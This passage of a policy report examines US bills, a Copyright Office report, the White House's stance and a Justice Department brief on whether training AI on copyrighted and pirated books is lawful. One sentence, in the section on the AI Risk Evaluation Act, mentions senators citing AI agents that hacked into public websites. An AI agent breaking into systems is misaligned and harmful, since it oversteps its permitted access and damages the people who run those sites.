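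The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cited an "urgent need for transparency" when it welcomed the bill. Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) lists the Authors Guild and the record companies' trade association among the bill's other supporters. The Copyright Office would have to decide what counts as "sufficiently detailed", and the difficulty of complying would depend largely on that decision. A developer might have to match millions of files against registration records, and a rule requiring only titles would be far easier to follow than one requiring a description of each work.

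### The COPIED Act and Blackburn's draft

Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich reintroduced the COPIED Act, S. 1396, in April 2025, before the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings. They meant it largely to deal with deepfakes. The bill covers content provenance information, data attached to a digital file to record where it came from. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, anyone training AI on copyrighted material that carries this information would need the owner's express, informed consent and would have to follow the owner's terms, including payment. Owners and state attorneys general could sue violators.

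Broadcasters supported the bill because it would stop developers from training on their news reports without consent and payment. *Senators propose COPIED Act* (2024), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, criticised an earlier version because it contained no exceptions and did not mention fair use.

Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would go furthest. The discussion draft, which she released in March 2026, runs to nearly 300 pages and covers subjects from child safety to data centres. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it seeks to establish that AI training is not fair use and would allow subpoenas about training data. That same month, the White House asked Congress to let the courts decide whether such training is fair use.

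Marsha Blackburn nonetheless presented the draft as a way to carry out President Trump's AI policy, and her office announced in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) that conservative leaders and advocates for creators supported it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, objected in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) to ruling out fair use categorically and warned that the draft would undermine American technological leadership.

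### The bills applied to *Bartz*

The table shows how differently the main bills would have applied to Anthropic's conduct if each had been law when the company acquired and used the books. It is unclear whether S. 2367 would apply to models already trained, as another analysis in the National Law Review notes.

| | Bought and scanned, used in training | Pirated, used in training | Pirated, never used in training |
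|---|---|---|---|
| Alsup's ruling | Scanning and training lawful | Training lawful; downloading and keeping unlawful | Downloading and keeping unlawful |
| S. 2367 | Liable without the author's consent | Liable without the author's consent | Liable without the author's consent |
| TRAIN Act | Must disclose if the owner asks | Must disclose if the owner asks | No duty |
| CLEAR Act | Must file a notice if registered | Must file a notice if registered | No duty |

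Under S. 2367, authors could sue Anthropic over books it bought second-hand and scanned, as well as over those it pirated, because a bookseller can't consent on an author's behalf. They could also sue over pirated books that Anthropic never used for training, because the bill covers collecting them as well as using them.

The bill's minimum payments would total less than Anthropic's settlement. If each of the 482,460 works on the settlement list had a different author, paying each author $1,000 would come to about $482 million, less than a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay. But the bill would also let authors sue if their copyrights were unregistered or if Anthropic had only bought and scanned their books. Punitive damages could greatly raise the total. The bill would not stop authors from also suing for copyright infringement.

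The TRAIN Act would let an author learn that Anthropic had trained on a book, but the company could respond with records that did not show whether the copy came from a bookshop or the pirate library LibGen. The author would not learn about pirated books that Anthropic had kept but never trained on.

The CLEAR Act has the same gap, and it may be larger. If Anthropic was right that it trained no commercially released model on books from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, and it never used its unreleased models commercially, the Act would never have required notice for those books. The TRAIN Act has no such limit, so a copyright owner could still ask about an unreleased model.

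The COPIED Act would probably have changed little. A scan of a printed book has no provenance information unless someone adds it, and the Act would protect a pirated e-book only if its provenance information was still attached. Blackburn's draft would reverse Alsup's ruling on training for both bought and pirated books.

None of these bills distinguishes, as Alsup did, between books a developer bought and books it pirated. The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would require the same disclosure for both and would not forbid training on either. S. 2367 and Blackburn's draft would restrict training on both, so they go well beyond the piracy that Hawley's hearing exposed. People who think authors deserve payment for training will see that as an advantage, since authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. But the evidence that Meta and Anthropic used pirate sites does not by itself show that training on purchased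 books is wrong.

### Blocking the pirate sites

Two bills from September 2026 specifically address piracy, but they target pirate websites and would not penalize companies that download from them. Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced the American Copyright Protection Act (H.R. 10364). On 24 September, a bipartisan group led by Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis introduced the DEFEND IP Act (S. 5529 in the Senate).

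*Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, by Ernesto Van der Sar of the news site TorrentFreak, explains how blocking would work under the DEFEND IP Act. A copyright owner would first ask a federal court to designate a site as a foreign piracy site, for instance because its operators designed it primarily for piracy. The owner could then ask the same judge for a renewable one-year order requiring internet providers to block the site. The orders could cover broadband companies with at least 50,000 subscribers and large DNS resolvers, the services that translate website names into numerical addresses.

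Issa's bill works much the same way but also covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through other servers. The DEFEND IP Act exempts companies that provide only VPNs.

Film studios and record companies support the DEFEND IP Act, a site-blocking bill. Zoe Lofgren's office argues in *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the bill avoids the faults of earlier proposals by requiring a court order for every block and letting providers choose the method. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, objects that an order to a global DNS resolver would block a site worldwide. In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls site-blocking a deeply flawed idea that would undermine basic internet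 infrastructure.

LibGen and Anna's Archive look like natural targets for such orders. Blocking them would make casual downloading harder, but a determined AI company could probably get around the block. It could download from a server abroad or, if it already had the torrent information, get the files from other users without visiting the blocked website.

### Where the bills stand

As of December 2026, all of these measures remain proposals. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on S. 2367 since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Its only cosponsors are Blumenthal and Welch, according to PolicyRisk's *S2367*. The Senate versions of the TRAIN, CLEAR and DEFEND IP Acts also went to the Judiciary Committee, and the COPIED Act went to the Commerce Committee. Blackburn's proposal is still a discussion draft.

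*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September for a vote on a different AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). In their letter, the senators cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

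Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress opens in January 2027, and its supporters must then reintroduce it and restart the committee process. The TRAIN Act has already lapsed once. Welch introduced the first version in November 2024, and BillTrack50's *TRAIN Act* lists it as dead on 3 January 2025, almost seven months before the current version appeared. Hawley, Blumenthal, Welch, Schiff and Curtis have terms that run past January 2027, so they could reintroduce their bills. The site-blocking bills will need some new sponsors because Issa is retiring and Tillis did not seek re-election.

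## The administration's defence of AI training and the response in Congress

The consent bills conflict with the position of the White House, which considers training on copyrighted works lawful. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, had taken a more mixed view in May 2025, six weeks before the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In September 2026 the Justice Department argued against part of the office's view in a brief supporting OpenAI. The department quoted *Bartz* on training but left out its holding on pirated books.

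### The Copyright Office's report

On 9 May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, its study of generative AI training. The office concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes how much space the office gave to weaknesses in the most popular arguments for fair use.

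One of those arguments is that training is transformative. The office treated this as a matter of degree, following the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Andy Warhol's foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince. A parodist has to copy the particular song being mocked, but publishers told the office that no single book is necessary for training, so a developer has less excuse for taking any one of them. AI companies replied that they use books only to learn statistical patterns, which Anthropic called "unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work". Judge Alsup later disagreed. He found the training fair overall but counted the second fair use factor against Anthropic because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the company had used the books for their "expressive qualities".

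The office also called the comparison between AI training and human learning "faulty". Alsup and the Justice Department later used versions of the comparison.

The office said that using pirated sources should count against fair use without settling the matter, a middle position that witnesses on both sides quoted at Hawley's hearing. It accepted that market dilution could also count against a developer. It advised the government to let the licensing market develop without intervention for now. It had reservations about compulsory licences, under which the law lets anyone use a work for a set fee, and about schemes that would make authors opt out.

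The day before the report came out, President Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, whose institution houses the Copyright Office. The day after it came out, the White House personnel office emailed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, that she was fired too, "effective immediately". SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, wrote that Trump "allegedly disagreed" with the report's recommendations. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Hayden was fired before the release, so the report may not be the whole explanation.

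Perlmutter sued. A trial judge, Timothy Kelly, refused to reinstate her while the case continued, but an appeals court reversed him two to one. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court left her in office on 30 June 2026, adding that this was "not a ruling on the merits". A day earlier the justices had widened the president's power to remove members of agency boards, and IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) predicts that this decision will influence her case. Reid's *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026) reports that Kelly then asked both sides for further briefs.

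### The White House framework

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of policies meant to speed up AI development. The plan did not address copyright, but Trump did so at the launch event on 23 July, two days after Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their consent bill. He said that developers could not be expected to pay for every book or article a model learns from, and he compared training to a person reading.

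The administration set out its position on 20 March 2026 in a legislative framework addressed to Congress. It said it believed that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law, acknowledged "arguments to the contrary", and said the courts should decide. Giella reports that it also asked Congress not to do anything that would "impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question.

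That request is incompatible with Blackburn's draft and hard to reconcile with S. 2367, since both would make developers liable for training that a court might find to be fair use. The disclosure bills are easier to reconcile with it because they would not change the fair use defence.

The White House suggested in its framework that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". Authors or publishers who agree on a price together could otherwise face a price-fixing claim. But the White House advised Congress not to specify when, or whether, a developer needs a licence. A group of authors would have limited bargaining power under such a law, since a developer confident of winning on fair use could decline to negotiate.

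### The Justice Department's brief

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan is now hearing the case along with about a dozen similar ones, including a suit by the Authors Guild. The U.S. Department of Justice submitted its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) to Stein on 1 September, three days before motions from both sides were due.

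A statement of interest is a brief that the department may file in a lawsuit that the government is not part of. The department does not need the judge's permission, and the judge does not have to follow the brief. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the statement backing OpenAI appears to be the government's first filing in any AI training case. The department's lawyers referred only to the *Times* and OpenAI for simplicity, but said their arguments applied similarly to book authors and publishers.

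The Justice Department began by arguing that rules that make it much harder to build AI in the United States threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who signed the brief, was blunter on social media, promising that the administration would not let the country fall behind because of "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" (quoted in Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

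On the first fair use factor, the department quoted Alsup's description of training as "transformative—spectacularly so". It reasoned that a newspaper article exists to inform or entertain a reader, while OpenAI copies the article so that a model can learn vocabulary, syntax and facts. It compared this with *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court let Google copy computer code so that programmers could use their existing skills on a new smartphone platform. The department thought the second factor, the nature of the work, probably favoured OpenAI, although the California judges, Alsup and Chhabria, had both counted it against the AI company.

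The department devoted about a third of the brief to the fourth factor, market harm, and much of that to rejecting dilution. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Market harm counts only when a use gives the public a substitute for the author's own expression.
2. The copies made during training show the public nothing, so they cannot be substitutes.
3. A model's outputs are a separate use, and a court should judge them separately.
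4. Even an output that competes with a book does no harm of the relevant kind unless it is substantially similar to that book, because nobody can own a genre.

The lawyers supported the last point with a 2026 article by Edward Lee, the professor who had defended fair use at Hawley's hearing. They also relied heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 appeals ruling that let Google scan library books and show short extracts in search results. They called Chhabria's contrary view "deeply flawed" and noted that he had reached it without briefing on the question.

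They illustrated the problem with the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They wrote that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published anything. They also quoted Alsup's remark that making people pay each time they draw on a book they have read would be "unthinkable".

The example misstates Chhabria's theory. He asked whether the copying done for training was fair, and counted later competition as one factor. Didion's typing might raise that question, but her later books would not each create a new debt. One writer also could not produce enough to flood a market, which was Chhabria's main worry.

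In a footnote, the department called Perlmutter's reasoning on dilution "threadbare" and mentioned that she was contesting her removal. It said the court owed her view no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Under the same principle, Stein can also reject the department's reading.

The department also argued that requiring developers to pay for licences would entrench the largest technology companies, because only they might be able to afford them, and that the fees would go disproportionately to "legacy media outlets" with large archives. It gave no figures for what licences would cost, and in another footnote it took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible. The argument is reasonable if fees are flat and high enough to shut out small developers, but the department did not discuss fees that rise with a developer's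 revenue.

### What the department left out about piracy

The brief does not address whether a company may take books from pirate sites. The department's lawyers described three stages in building a model: acquiring the material, training on it and producing outputs. They wrote that each "may present distinct questions of copyright law" and addressed only training. The word "pirate" appears only in the name of Pirate Wires, a publication they cited on data centres and water. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* (2026) concludes that the brief "sidesteps" the use of pirated material.

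All four passages they quoted from *Bartz* concern training, and one fits the *Times* case poorly. In it, Alsup observed that Anthropic's training did not lead to exact copies or "infringing knockoffs" reaching the public, but the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had never alleged that it did. The *Times* alleges that ChatGPT can reproduce parts of its articles. The department answered that any such outputs have no bearing on whether training is fair use.

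The department's insistence on judging each use separately supports the part of *Bartz* it did not quote, in which Alsup judged Anthropic's library separately from its training. The department accused Chhabria of merging different uses, but Meta had benefited because he did not separate its downloads from its training. An author suing an AI company over pirated downloads could therefore cite the government's brief, though the company could answer that files downloaded only for training are part of the training use.

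Authors suing OpenAI have raised a "download claim" over books from pirate websites. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Authors Spar Over Piracy Claim in AI Training Suit* (2025) describes a hearing at which OpenAI's lawyer objected that the claim was new and would bring in authors whose books the company had downloaded but never used. Anthropic lost in *Bartz* partly because it kept books of that kind. Even if Stein accepts everything the department wrote about training, that would not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully download those books.

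### Replies to the brief

The *Times* and four other news publishers filed a 21-page response on 28 September, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarises. The publishers argued that the statement deserved "no weight at all", because the department had written it before seeing the parties' evidence and fair use depends on the facts of each case. They also complained that the department had not engaged with the Copyright Office's report, including its view on pirate sources. The complaint is accurate on piracy, but the department did respond to the office on dilution.

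Matthew Sag, a law professor who has written about this kind of copying since 2009, agreed with the department that training is highly transformative and that dilution is not a harm copyright recognises. He called the filing "a huge victory for OpenAI". But he found its separation of training from outputs "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He wrote that it would be artificial to say those imitations were no evidence of why someone had copied the novels.

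Sag's example is extreme, and he doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would mind conceding it. Developers train on huge and varied collections, and he thinks that a few passages extracted from a model under abnormal conditions prove little. But the concession matters to the department's argument, because if outputs can sometimes show what the training was for, a judge has to consider evidence about outputs before ruling on training.

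### Whether licensing can work

Sag wished the department had said more about licensing. He wrote that collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as it does for songs, but "simply won't scale into the billions". Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), and the widely reported licensing deals cover a tiny fraction of that. He expects a market only for certain concentrated, high-value sources, such as the discussion site Reddit.

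The Copyright Office was more hopeful about voluntary licensing. The Congressional Research Service cites two scholars who differ on it. One suggests several models, including collective licensing, services that combine content from many owners like television streaming, and compulsory licences. The other doubts that collecting organisations would be practical for training data, but notes that some large rights holders have made their own deals with AI companies. The news publishers told Stein that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend.

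Much of this disagreement comes from treating all training data alike. Sag's objection is strong for the open web, where a developer would have to trace the owners of billions of posts and pages, but weaker for books. By April 2026, owners had claimed about 91% of the works in the *Bartz* settlement, so most owners could be found and were willing to come forward for money. These were easy cases, because the list left out unregistered books and about $3,000 a book is a strong incentive, but they show that paying for several hundred thousand books is possible.

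The department noted that publishers can sell developers access to paywalled or constantly updated material even if training is fair use. That helps newspapers more than novelists, because a developer needs only one copy of a published novel. If Alsup was right about both training and piracy, the developer can buy that copy second-hand without paying the author.

### The response in Congress

In June 2026, before the department filed its brief, the House passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, which concerns control of the Copyright Office. It passed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, objected that the bill was presented as a technical reorganisation but would bring fundamental change. Like the other pending bills, H.R. 6028 will lapse in January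 unless it becomes law first.

A House subcommittee also held a hearing on piracy and AI on 30 June, the day of the Supreme Court's order on Perlmutter. *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) described AI companies as exploiting creators by using their work "without consent or compensation".

The Justice Department's filing then raised questions about the executive branch's own process. Unnamed sources told the news site Axios that the filing had surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which also advises the government on copyright (Fischer and Flynn, 2026, *Scoop*). Both offices declined to comment. Fischer and Flynn also note that no career antitrust lawyers signed the brief, although they sign many statements of interest. Their absence is weak evidence of impropriety,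 since the case is about copyright and one of the signers heads the department's Civil Division.

In November, House Democrats prepared a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche, whom Trump had earlier named acting Librarian of Congress and whom Perlmutter is suing. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 17 November that Chellie Pingree of Maine was circulating the letter. The other signers were Becca Balint, Deborah Ross, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Judy Chu, Jared Huffman and Ro Khanna.

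They asked for all drafts of the statement and the names of any outside companies or organisations that had supplied legal analysis, briefing materials or other communications about it. They also asked why the department had intervened after the White House had said the courts should decide, and requested answers to all their questions by the end of November. The two positions are compatible because a brief leaves the decision with the judge, but by filing one the department did not stay out of the case.

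The lawmakers suspect that a company may have influenced the brief, but the article describes no evidence that one did. The department did not immediately respond to Axios, and no answer to the letter appears to have been made public by early December. Democrats will be better placed to press for an answer in January, when they take control of both houses and can issue subpoenas through committees.

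No Republican had backed the letter when Fischer reported on it. Hawley and Blackburn are senators, so their absence from a House letter means little. But neither seems to have publicly challenged the department's brief, though it contradicts their earlier proposals.

### Where the OpenAI case stands

In September both sides asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026) gave 6 November as the deadline for reply briefs, with no hearing date set. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders that day. The publishers' association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the copyright owners. The American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator, support OpenAI and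 Microsoft. Sag filed in support of neither side.

Stein's ruling will also interest book publishers with newer lawsuits against Google and Meta. Albanese notes in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) that those suits depend heavily on the dilution theory that the department rejected. Neither *Bartz* nor *Kadrey* binds Stein, since both come from trial judges in California. He must follow *Authors Guild v. Google*, which was decided by the court that would hear any appeal from his fair use ruling.
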